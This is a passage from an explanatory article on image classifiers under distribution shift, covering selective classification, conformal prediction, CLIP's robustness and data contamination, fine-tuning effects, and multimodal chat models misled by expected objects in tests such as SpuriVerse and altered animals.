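$$coverage = \frac{n_{answered}}{n} \qquad selective\ risk = \frac{n_{answered\ and\ wrong}}{n_{answered}}$$

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong. If it refuses the 200 images it is least confident about, and these include 70 of the errors, coverage is 80% and the risk falls from 10% to 30/800, or 3.75%. A stricter threshold usually lowers the risk further but leaves more work for people. *ShiftGuard* (2026) treats the risk as undefined when the classifier refuses everything, because a risk of zero would give a useless system a perfect score.

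Unlike out-of-distribution detection, selective classification aims to refuse images that the classifier would get wrong, whether or not they are unfamiliar. How well it does this depends on the order of the classifier's confidences. With two categories, temperature scaling changes the confidences but not their order, so at a given coverage the classifier refuses the same images as before. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling greatly lowered the ECE but did not improve the choice of images to refuse. Ensembles did improve that choice, because they can change the order of the confidences.

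A threshold chosen on old images does not guarantee the same risk on new ones. Suppose the same classifier gets 300 of 1,000 images wrong at a new hospital, and its threshold refuses 300 images, including only 150 of the errors. Coverage is still 70%, but the risk is now 150/700, or 21%. The 2025 study tested selective classifiers on artificial data and on the Camelyon17 slides, and concluded that they become confidently wrong under shift.

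### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of categories, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a target of 90%:

1. Set aside some labelled images, say 99, that played no part in training.
2. For each of them, compute 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct category.
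3. Sort these 99 values and take the 90th smallest, $q$.
4. For a new image, return every category with a probability of at least $1 - q$.

If $q$ is 0.8, the set for the cat photograph contains cat (0.67) and dog (0.24) but not fox (0.09).

The guarantee requires the 99 images and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. The new image's value is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct category. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument also holds for a bad network, although a bad network produces large sets.

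The 90% coverage is an average over all images. If nine in ten patients are healthy, prediction sets can reach it by including the correct label for every healthy patient and no sick ones. At a new clinic where half of the patients are sick, coverage would then fall to 50%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that coverage can fail when either the images or the label frequencies change, and that the guarantee does not apply to individual categories. The guarantee is no help with the toaster, because no set of animal labels contains the right answer.

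Recent work replaces exchangeability with a limit on how far the distribution may move. This shift can be measured by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested this approach on ImageNet images with noise, motion blur and fog. Ordinary split conformal prediction fell below its 90% coverage target, and its coverage kept falling as the corruption became stronger. Methods that allowed for a shift had higher coverage, and one kept its guarantee at the two mildest of the five corruption strengths, but all of them got worse under stronger corruption.

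Other methods use unlabelled images from the new source. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) estimate how much coverage is lost in a shift and recover some of it, without knowing the type of shift in advance. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) use the network's own answers as substitute labels. They prove a minimum coverage that depends on the classifier's loss at the old source and on how far each category's features have moved. In their experiments, the method reduced the loss of coverage but returned larger sets. Unlabelled images alone cannot show how far each category has moved, so a user has to assume a limit.

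If labels are available, a simpler remedy is to collect a new calibration set for each domain, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions* suggests. Calibrating on 99 randomly chosen, labelled images from the new hospital restores the 90% guarantee for further images from that hospital, without retraining the network.

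## CLIP: whether training on web images removes the problem

Recalibrating a model at every new hospital requires new labels. An alternative is to train a model on so many kinds of image that few remain unfamiliar. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) came close to this with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million web images and their accompanying text.

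### Learning from captions

The researchers searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, taken mostly from English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each. They first trained a network to predict the exact wording of each caption, but it learned slowly, because people write very different things about similar pictures. CLIP has the easier task of matching the captions in a batch to their images.

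An image encoder turns image $i$ into a list of numbers $u_i$, and a text encoder turns caption $j$ into a list $t_j$ of the same size. Both lists are scaled to length 1, so their product $u_i \cdot t_j$ is 1 when they point in the same direction. In a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss for image $i$ is

$$-\ln \frac{e^{c\,u_i \cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{c\,u_i \cdot t_j}}$$

where $c$ is a scale that training also adjusts, up to a limit of 100. This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with captions in place of categories. A second term does the same for each caption, with the images as the options. This is called contrastive training, because it raises the similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of all the others. CLIP's batches had 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

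To classify a photograph, the user writes each category name into a sentence such as "A photo of a cat", and CLIP chooses the sentence most similar to the image. If the similarities are 0.27 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.22 for fox, multiplying them by $c = 100$ gives scores of 27, 25 and 22, and softmax then gives cat a probability of 0.88. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled photographs of the categories. The wording matters because a category name alone can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one category for the bird called a crane and another for the machine. Using a sentence instead of the name alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 different sentences added another 3.5 points.

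Captions, like labels, don't mark which pixels belong to the cow. If most web photographs of cows show them on grass, a feature that responds to grass helps to match those photographs with captions that mention cows. However, a large training batch probably contains other captions about fields and meadows, so grass alone will rarely be enough to identify the right caption.

### Results on the ImageNet variants

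The best CLIP model was right on 76.2% of the ImageNet validation images, as many as the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images. The table compares it with one of the best earlier networks, a large EfficientNet. The last column is for CLIP after the researchers fitted a new last layer to ImageNet's training images. Accuracies are in percent:

| Test images | EfficientNet | CLIP, category names | CLIP, fitted last layer |
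|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.3 | 76.2 | 85.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 80.2 | 70.1 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 47.6 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 74.7 | 88.9 | 84.2 |
| ObjectNet (household objects in odd positions) | 68.5 | 72.3 | 66.2 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled a ResNet-50) | 84.9 | 77.2 | 75.3 |

(Some of these tests cover far fewer categories than ImageNet, which makes them easier in that respect, so the rows are not comparable with one another.)

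The EfficientNet is more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but does worse on sketches, renditions and ObjectNet. The probit line for ImageNetV2 predicts that a network with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet will score 64.3% on ImageNetV2. CLIP scored 70.1%, so its effective robustness is 5.8 points, whereas ResNet-152 had almost none. Across seven such tests, CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted images by up to 75%.

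Some of this advantage has little to do with vision. Two of the seven tests use video frames and have broad categories such as "person", which ImageNet lacks. A network trained on ImageNet gets credit for "person" if it answers "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver", whereas CLIP can answer "person" directly. Using each test's own category names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by about 5 points, mostly because of large gains on a few tests.

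The advantage also seems limited to newly collected images. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirmed the advantage for natural distribution shifts, but found that CLIP was generally no more robust than the corresponding standard models on the rest of the benchmark.

### Language, quantity or the source of the images

CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in the number of its training images, their source, the use of captions in training, the use of category names in testing, and the contrastive loss. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined all five differences. They ruled out the number of images because Miller and colleagues, among others, had already found that it does not affect effective robustness.

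To test the effect of language, Fang et al. (2022) recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. The category's name appears in 94% of these texts. The researchers then trained a CLIP model on the images with their texts and an ordinary classifier on the same images with their labels. On most of the shifted tests, accuracy rose with ImageNet accuracy along the same line for both kinds of model, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness, which is accuracy on a shifted test beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts.

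These models were weak, with the one trained on full captions reaching only 31.5% on ImageNet. But *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also found no effective robustness in CLIP models trained on these captions. Those models typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on shifted images.

Fang and colleagues also tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness without its language training. They used 14.8 million captioned Flickr photographs from the YFCC collection, on which CLIP models do become robust. They started with a network that had been trained on the images alone to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. They then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, while a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions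 scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness.

The other two explanations also failed. Contrastive losses gave little or no effective robustness to networks trained on ImageNet. Some ways of wording the category names raised CLIP's effective robustness, but only by making it less accurate. Replacing some of its answers with random guesses has the same effect, because random guesses are equally accurate on every test set.

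Fang and colleagues conclude that the source of the images is the main cause. Captions help indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied images that nobody has labelled.

The source of the training images can greatly change a network's accuracy on particular subjects while barely changing its average accuracy. Radford and colleagues trained one network on about 15 million YFCC photographs and another of the same design on an equally large sample of their own web collection. Average zero-shot accuracy over their tests was 29.6% for the YFCC network and 30.0% for the other. But the YFCC network's accuracy was 19.9% on bird species, compared with 4.5% for the other network, and 3.8% on car models, compared with 10.9%. The researchers suspect that these differences reflect how many photographs of birds and cars each collection contains.

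### Near-duplicates of the test images

If the source matters, one possible reason is sample contamination, which means that a web collection already contains the test images or close copies of them. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) looked for it in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images that researchers use to train CLIP models. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's own training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with a duplicate, but only 35% of those without any similar training image.

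That comparison doesn't prove that the copies helped, because sketches with many copies online may also be clearer. The researchers therefore removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. They started with a version of LAION containing about 200 million images and added ImageNet's training images. For each test sketch, they used another CLIP model's features to find the most similar ImageNet training image, then deleted every web image that was even more similar to the sketch. This left a collection no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

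Removing 8.3 million training images that resembled the test images lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. The similar images therefore explain only about 5 of the 36 points by which CLIP exceeded that expected score. The same procedure lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 72.9% to 69.5% and on ObjectNet by only 0.3 points.

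But the procedure only deletes images that resemble a test image in both content and style. It may delete a drawing of a dog but keep drawings of cats and horses, from which CLIP could still learn how people draw animals. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raise this possibility and do not claim to have measured how well CLIP performs on an entirely new style.

### Training on photographs alone

In a later study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), the same group, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, measured this problem, which they call domain contamination. A training set is contaminated in this sense if it contains images in the style of the test, whether or not they resemble any particular test image. To remove a whole style from a collection of 200 million images, the group needed a program that could recognise that style.

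One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based on texture. Photographs and realistic computer graphics that keep fine surface detail count as natural, while sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified surfaces count as renditions. A tattoo on a clearly visible arm is ambiguous. When two other people relabelled 3,000 of the images, the majority label matched the original 93% of the time.

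The researchers trained several style classifiers on 13,000 of these images and kept the best one for each style. They set the thresholds so strictly that 98% of the validation images classified as natural, or as renditions, were classified correctly. As a result, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions. The researchers then applied them to the 200 million images, which yielded 57 million natural images, called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions. Nearly two thirds of the images were in neither set.

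By this strict count, at least 7.9% of the web collection consists of renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. The true share is probably much higher, since 26% of the 19,000 images in the labelled sample were renditions. The collection from the 2023 study, without its near-duplicates, still contained at least 6.4% renditions.

The researchers then trained CLIP models on sets of about 57 million images. They also used the style classifiers to clean the test sets, because some of these contained images in the wrong style. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests in percent:

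| Training images | Tests with natural images | Tests with renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing less than a quarter of the natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. Adding more natural images did not close the gap with models trained on random web images. With training sets of 4 to 57 million images, a model trained only on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate as one trained on random web images on most of the rendition tests.

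The absence of ambiguous images can't explain this, because the mixed sets lack them too. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appear in each style, so some categories may be common in drawings and rare in photographs. That could explain part of the gap, though the model trained on natural images did well on photographs of largely the same categories.

The mixing experiments also show that training on photographs helps a network recognise drawings. When the researchers added renditions to fixed sets of natural images, models trained on larger sets needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. The best proportion is less clear, because the paper's text recommends one to three natural images per rendition, while a figure caption gives one to three renditions per natural image. Equal numbers fall within both ranges.

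### Generalisation or coverage

There is strong evidence that most of CLIP's success on drawings and paintings comes from having trained on drawings and paintings. Radford and colleagues already suspected this in 2021, when they attributed the large gain on ImageNet-R to creative content in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web images "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains, which slightly overstates the case. An accuracy of 17.8% on tests with hundreds of categories is far above chance, so some generalisation took place.

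The conclusion also doesn't hold for every test. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist almost entirely of photographs, the model trained only on natural images had about as much effective robustness as the others, so renditions do not explain CLIP's advantage on new photographs. Web photographs may include more chairs lying on their backs than ImageNet does, in which case this advantage would also come from coverage, but none of these studies tested this by removing such photographs.

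Someone who needs a program that recognises drawings has little reason to care whether it learned from drawings, so wide coverage is a good answer for them, and the mixing experiments suggest that it is easy to achieve. Whether a program can generalise beyond the kinds of images it was trained on matters when the web hardly contains the kind it has to recognise. Zero-shot CLIP was weak on satellite photographs and on tumours in lymph node slides. It read 88.4% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, while a simple classifier that adds up weighted pixels scored 92.5% after training on such digits. Radford and colleagues doubt that zero-shot tests are fair for tumours, since most people couldn't find them without training either, but that objection doesn't apply to digits.

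Whether a set of images tests generalisation therefore depends on what the model was trained on. Sketches were a new domain for networks trained on ImageNet, but CLIP's training data already includes them. The same problem affects the robustness scores of newer models, such as Perception Encoder. One cannot tell how much of a score is due to generalisation without knowing how much of each test's style was in the training data.

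### Animals in unexpected places

Training on varied images does not necessarily teach a model to separate an animal from its usual surroundings, because most web photographs of camels also show them in deserts. CounterAnimal, a test from 2024, divides photographs of 45 kinds of animal into an easy group and a hard group, which is meant to show the animals against unusual backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reports that a mid-sized CLIP model got 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong.

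They argue that the background is not the main reason for this difference. The two groups also differ in other ways, such as the animals' poses. To find the source of each error, they divided the image into regions with similar features, hid one region at a time from the network, and measured how far the image's similarity to CLIP's chosen category fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the regions that mattered lay mostly outside the animal, which was true of only about 6% of the errors in the easy group and 7% in the hard group. In about 60% of all errors, the important regions lay on the animal and CLIP had confused it with a similar one, such as a jaguar with a cheetah.

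This method probably underestimates the background's influence. It shows which regions make the picture similar to "cheetah", but not why "cheetah" scored higher than "jaguar". If the animal matches both names almost equally well, a small contribution from the background can decide between them, and the error still counts as a confusion between animals.

Their second experiment changes the background directly, and the effect is much larger. For a collection called COVAR, they took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet categories and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. The same CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs. Accuracy hardly changed for some categories but fell by more than 50 points for others, so the average is a poor predictor of how CLIP will do on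 any one category. The background may not account for the entire drop, because an editing model can also damage the object or make the whole picture look artificial.

CLIP also uses unwanted cues other than backgrounds. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to express CLIP's internal features for each image as a combination of at most 64 components, drawn from a set of 30,000. Many components correspond to a recognisable concept, and the researchers estimated how much each one contributed to particular answers. They found hundreds of components with unexpected roles, linked to words with several meanings, compound nouns, text visible in the picture and peculiarities of the image collection. Larger CLIP models also had such problems.

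### Why fine-tuning can undo the gain

Fine-tuning means training a finished network further on a smaller labelled collection. It usually improves accuracy on images like those in the collection. When Radford and colleagues fitted a new last layer to ImageNet, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy on the seven shifted tests fell slightly. Only ImageNetV2, whose photographs are most like ImageNet's, showed a clear gain. Even there, the probit line predicts 75.4% for a network with the new ImageNet accuracy and CLIP scored 75.9%, so its effective robustness had dropped from 5.8 points to 0.5.

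A classifier fitted to a few examples per category kept part of CLIP's effective robustness, but the advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. *Interpreting CLIP* reports that CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet were less robust than before but still clearly more robust than networks trained only on ImageNet.

Radford and colleagues left CLIP's features unchanged and trained only a new last layer. This layer gave weight to whatever separates ImageNet's categories in ImageNet's photographs, including spurious correlations that the category names do not contain. Dreyer and colleagues likewise found that linear classifiers trained on CLIP's features were more vulnerable than classification by name to spurious correlations in the training collection. One of these classifiers, trained to recognise skin lesions, relied on features of the background, and correcting this made it more robust.

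Training the whole network adds a second problem, because the features change for the new images but not for others. In an invented example, a network computes a single feature

$$h = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$$

where $x_1$ is 1 for a photographed cat, $x_2$ is 1 for a drawn cat, and each is otherwise 0. Earlier training has set $b_1$ and $b_2$ to 1. A new last layer multiplies $h$ by $v$, which starts at 0, and the loss is the squared difference between the result and a target score of 2. If all the fine-tuning images are photographs, training increases $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 2. With very small steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of −1, which gives $v = 1.25$ and $b_1 = 1.60$. Since no drawings appear, $b_2$ remains 1. A photographed cat now scores 2, but a drawn one scores only 1.25.

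Training the last layer first avoids this. If the features are held fixed while it trains, $v$ rises to 2 and the loss on the photographs falls to zero. Training the whole network afterwards changes nothing, and a drawn cat also scores 2. In a real network some loss remains, so the features still change, but less. The last layer can still learn spurious correlations.

Weight averaging can help with both problems. It combines the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

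$$w = (1-\alpha)\,w_{old} + \alpha\,w_{new}$$

If only the last layer has changed, averaging its weights is the same as averaging the scores. Suppose a photograph and a drawing both show a cat. In the photograph, the cat score minus the dog score is −0.5 with the old weights and 3 with the new ones. In the drawing, it is 2 with the old weights and −1 with the new ones, so each version gets one picture wrong. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the differences are 1.25 and 0.5, so both answers are right, as they are for any $\alpha$ between about 0.14 and 0.67. When all the layers have changed, averaging the weights only approximates averaging the scores, because weights in different layers multiply one another. The method therefore works best when fine-tuning has changed the weights only slightly.

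Choosing $\alpha$ can be difficult. The user can't tell from photographs in the fine-tuning collection whether 0.5 is better than 1, because the new weights already do well on them, so at least a few images from elsewhere are needed. Radford and colleagues had the opposite problem when they tried a related method for small numbers of examples, which penalised moving the last layer away from the weights that the category names provide. Their search for the best setting often chose a penalty so strong that the classifier barely changed.

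## Multimodal chat models: expected objects against visible ones

CLIP can only compare a picture with sentences that someone has already written, whereas a multimodal chat model takes a picture and a question and writes its own answer. In a typical design, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of features, and a small connecting network converts these into the form a language model uses for words. The language model then predicts the answer word by word from the picture and the question. Qwen3-VL, for example, joins an encoder from the SigLIP 2 family to a language model called Qwen3 (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*). The language model has learned facts from its training text, such as that chickens have two legs, so its answer depends on both the picture and what such pictures usually show.

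An invented example shows how the second influence can win. Suppose a picture shows a chicken with three legs. In pictures of chickens, two legs are 999 times as common as three, but the features computed from this picture are 100 times as probable for three legs as for two. Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$\frac{p(\text{two} \mid image)}{p(\text{three} \mid image)} = 999 \times \frac{1}{100} \approx 10$$

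"Two" is still the better guess, with a probability of about 91%. Chat models do not explicitly do this calculation, but training on ordinary pictures favours answers that agree with it. This bias helps when a leg is hidden behind a bush but causes errors when the picture is unusual.

### SpuriVerse

The makers of Waterbirds knew how often each bird appeared on each background because they had composed the images. Few people can check how often umbrellas appear with rain in a chat model's training data. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from a model's mistakes and worked backwards:

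1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing collections and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then judged which of these errors a misleading cue could explain, which left 1,717. Human annotators accepted 194 and corrected the suggested cues where necessary.
3. For each of these, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. If the question is about the weather and the answer is "sunny", one scene might include a person with an umbrella.
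4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description, and people checked them.
5. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max answered the question for every picture. The researchers kept a pattern if at least one model was 30 or more percentage points less accurate with the cue than without it.

This left 124 patterns, each with its original image and the ten generated pictures that contain the cue. The last step can let through cues that have no effect. If each model were right half the time with or without the cue, a difference of three pictures in ten would still appear by chance in about 13% of comparisons, so with three independent models, about a third of these cues would pass. The researchers kept 64% of the candidates, so many of the patterns are probably real, but some may not be.

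The patterns are also mixed. In a third of them, the model infers another object or an activity from one object, as when it says that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. In 37%, the model answers about the most prominent thing in the picture, such as a figure jumping in the middle, when the question is about somebody sitting in the corner. A few involve plain resemblance, such as a mannequin mistaken for a person, which is hard to call a spurious correlation.

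Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the accuracy of eight of them in percent. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same four collections:

| Model | Original images with misleading cue | Generated images with misleading cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
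| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1 | 42.9 | 78.8 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original images. GPT-4o's 15.3% means little, because the researchers chose these images based on its mistakes. The other models' results are more informative. A model that merely found the images confusing would score about as well as guessing, so their lower scores suggest that they tend to choose the same wrong answers as GPT-4o. The gap between the first and last columns overstates the effect of the cues, because nobody selected the ordinary questions for difficulty.

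### What fine-tuning gained and cost

Warning the models helped somewhat. When the prompt told GPT-4o to describe possible misleading cues and then answer without relying on them, its accuracy on the original images rose from 16% to 42%. Asking it to reason step by step raised accuracy only to 25%.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two open models on most of the patterns and tested them on the fifth that they had held back, about 25 patterns. The table gives accuracy in percent, on original images with a misleading cue and on ordinary questions:

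| Fine-tuning images (2025) | Llama 3.2 11B, misleading | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, misleading | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Original, with cue | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Generated, with cue | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Generated, with cue, plus ordinary | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

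Fine-tuning on generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on cues that were absent from the fine-tuning data. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general ability to ignore the dominant cue, and that part of their earlier accuracy on ordinary questions had come from shortcuts.

The results could also be explained by the models learning to avoid whatever answer usually goes with the scene, since that tempting answer is generally wrong in the fine-tuning pictures. This rule would work on new misleading cues but fail on ordinary questions, where the usual answer is generally right. Testing the fine-tuned models on the generated pictures without the cue would help to tell the two explanations apart.

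### Animals with an extra leg

SpuriVerse shows that an unexpected scene can mislead a model, but its questions vary a lot in difficulty. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used simpler questions about familiar things with one detail changed. They had an image generator add a leg to 91 animals, which gave 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, and rejected pictures in which the legs were unclear. They then asked a neutral question, "How many legs does this animal have?" They made similar changes to logos, flags and other subjects.

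Five models answered: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On a small set of unaltered pictures, all five identified every subject and gave every count correctly. The table shows their average accuracy on the test images in percent:

| Subject | Change | Accuracy (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | one leg added | 2.1 |
| Game boards | one row or column added or removed | 2.3 |
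| Car and shoe logos | stripes, circles or other elements changed | 6.1 |
| Flags | one star or stripe added or removed | 9.3 |
| Grids with a regular pattern | one cell breaks the pattern | 22.4 |
| Chess pieces at the start of a game | one piece removed or replaced | 26.3 |
| Optical illusions | true answer reversed in half of the images | 50.9 |

The questions about illusions were yes-or-no, so 50.9% accuracy is no better than guessing. On the reversed images alone, accuracy was 23.7%. Average accuracy across the seven subject areas was 17.1%, and the best model, o4-mini, reached 20.3%. Wrong answers were typically the usual number for the object. Models answered four for the legs of a five-legged puma and three for the stripes on an Adidas-like shoe that had four. About 76% of all answers matched the ones that Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which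 came out later in 2025, behaved similarly.

### Recognition, counting or the question

The models recognised the puma, since they gave the number of legs that pumas have, but they may have missed the extra leg. Accuracy was lower on car logos (0.4%) than on shoe logos (17.6%), perhaps because a logo takes up less of the picture on a car than on a shoe. But changing the image size made little difference.

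Vo and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier on the features from chat models' image encoders, and it told the leg counts apart with 95.3% accuracy. The information therefore seems to reach the language model, which then fails to use it. (The encoders can't have come from the five commercial models, whose features are not public. The linear classifier might also have detected traces of the editing instead of the legs.)

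Poor counting is harder to rule out as an explanation. A perfect score on unaltered animals does not show that a model can count, because the model could have recalled the answer. The grids are a better test, since Vo and colleagues invented the patterns and no model could know them from text. Accuracy on the grids was still only 22.4%, and more than half of the wrong answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells. Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, which their developers had trained to count, averaged 36% on the full test, about twice the average of the five larger commercial models.

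Removing the background helped by a similar amount. It raised the five models' average accuracy from 17% to 38% and lowered the share of expected answers from 76% to 35%. Accuracy rose by only about half as much as the share of expected answers fell, so many of the answers that no longer matched the expected number were still wrong. The familiar scene seems to prompt the expected answer, and the models also seem to miscount often without that prompt.

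A third possibility is that the models misunderstand the question and report how many legs a puma normally has, which would be a reasonable reading in conversation. However, telling them to rely only on details in the image improved accuracy only marginally, and they also failed when asked whether the picture showed an animal with four legs. Accuracy on such yes-or-no questions was 100% for original images and 25% for altered ones. In SpuriVerse, inattention to the question better explains the error about the figure in the corner, because the model describes the wrong person. The error about the skier is more likely a failure to recognise the activity.

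Reasoning before answering made the clearest difference for chess pieces, where Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini scored between 27% and 44% and the two models that didn't reason first scored about 9%. It made almost no difference for legs. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to about 40%, then fell. This doesn't show that too much reasoning causes errors, because models may reason longest about the hardest pictures.

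### Pictures that defy common sense

Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, built a broader test called ContraSense. GPT-4.1 wrote captions for impossible or unlikely scenes, such as a burning ice cube or a cat larger than a house, and an image generator drew them. Five people checked the results and kept 4,698 of 18,000 candidates. Each image has six five-option questions, which cover the type of object, its colour, the number of objects, their relation, whether an object is counterintuitive, and the main anomaly. The researchers also made a set of normal images in much the same way.

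Each image's score is the lowest of its six question scores, so a model gets credit for an image only if all six answers are right. The table gives the average of these scores in percent:

| Answered by | Normal images | Counterintuitive images |
|---|---|---|
| People | not reported | 96.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 92.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.4 | 52.0 |
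| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.7 | 47.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 79.2 | 36.9 |

This rule makes the gap look larger than it is for single questions. If errors were spread evenly and independently over the six questions, a model scoring 60.0% would answer about 92% of single questions correctly, and one scoring 86.1% would answer 97.5% correctly.

The scores on normal images also overstate how well the models use the pictures. Lin and colleagues replaced every picture with noise and repeated one of the six questions. For the normal set, this question was about common sense, and the models still answered it correctly more than 95% of the time on average. The matching question about the anomaly requires the picture, so part of the drop in scores comes from replacing a question that needed no vision with one that does.

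The paper is from 2026, but all the models in it date from 2025 or earlier, so its results, like those of SpuriVerse and the altered animals, do not show how the leading commercial models of autumn 2026 would perform.

### Chat models as ordinary image classifiers

Tests with strange pictures don't measure how well chat models recognise ordinary ones. Kisel and colleagues tested five chat models on ImageNet, along with models from the CLIP family and networks trained on ImageNet's labels. They used GPT-4o because they had technical problems accessing the newer GPT-5.

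They first relabelled 31,250 validation images from 625 categories, leaving out most of the animals that only experts can tell apart. About 38% of the images received more than one label, and in nearly 10% the original label was not among the new ones. A prediction counts as correct if it matches any of the new labels. Accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Model (tested 2026) | Original labels | New labels |
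|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 62.0 | 70.6 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 64.3 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 68.7 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 82.4 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version tested | 84.1 | 87.1 |
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet labels | 90.1 | 90.0 |

With the new labels, GPT-4o trailed EVA-02 by 7.7 points instead of 13.7. EVA-02 had probably learned some of ImageNet's labelling habits, including the mistakes. On images with a single new label that contradicts the old one, EVA-02 was right 27% of the time and GPT-4o 38%. But the new labels also contain errors. When annotators rechecked images whose old and new labels disagreed, they adopted GPT-4o's answer, alone or alongside an existing label, in about half of the disputed cases.

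Some of the remaining errors resemble those in SpuriVerse. For a picture of a T-shirt, sunglasses and a bubble, both GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL answered "scuba diver".

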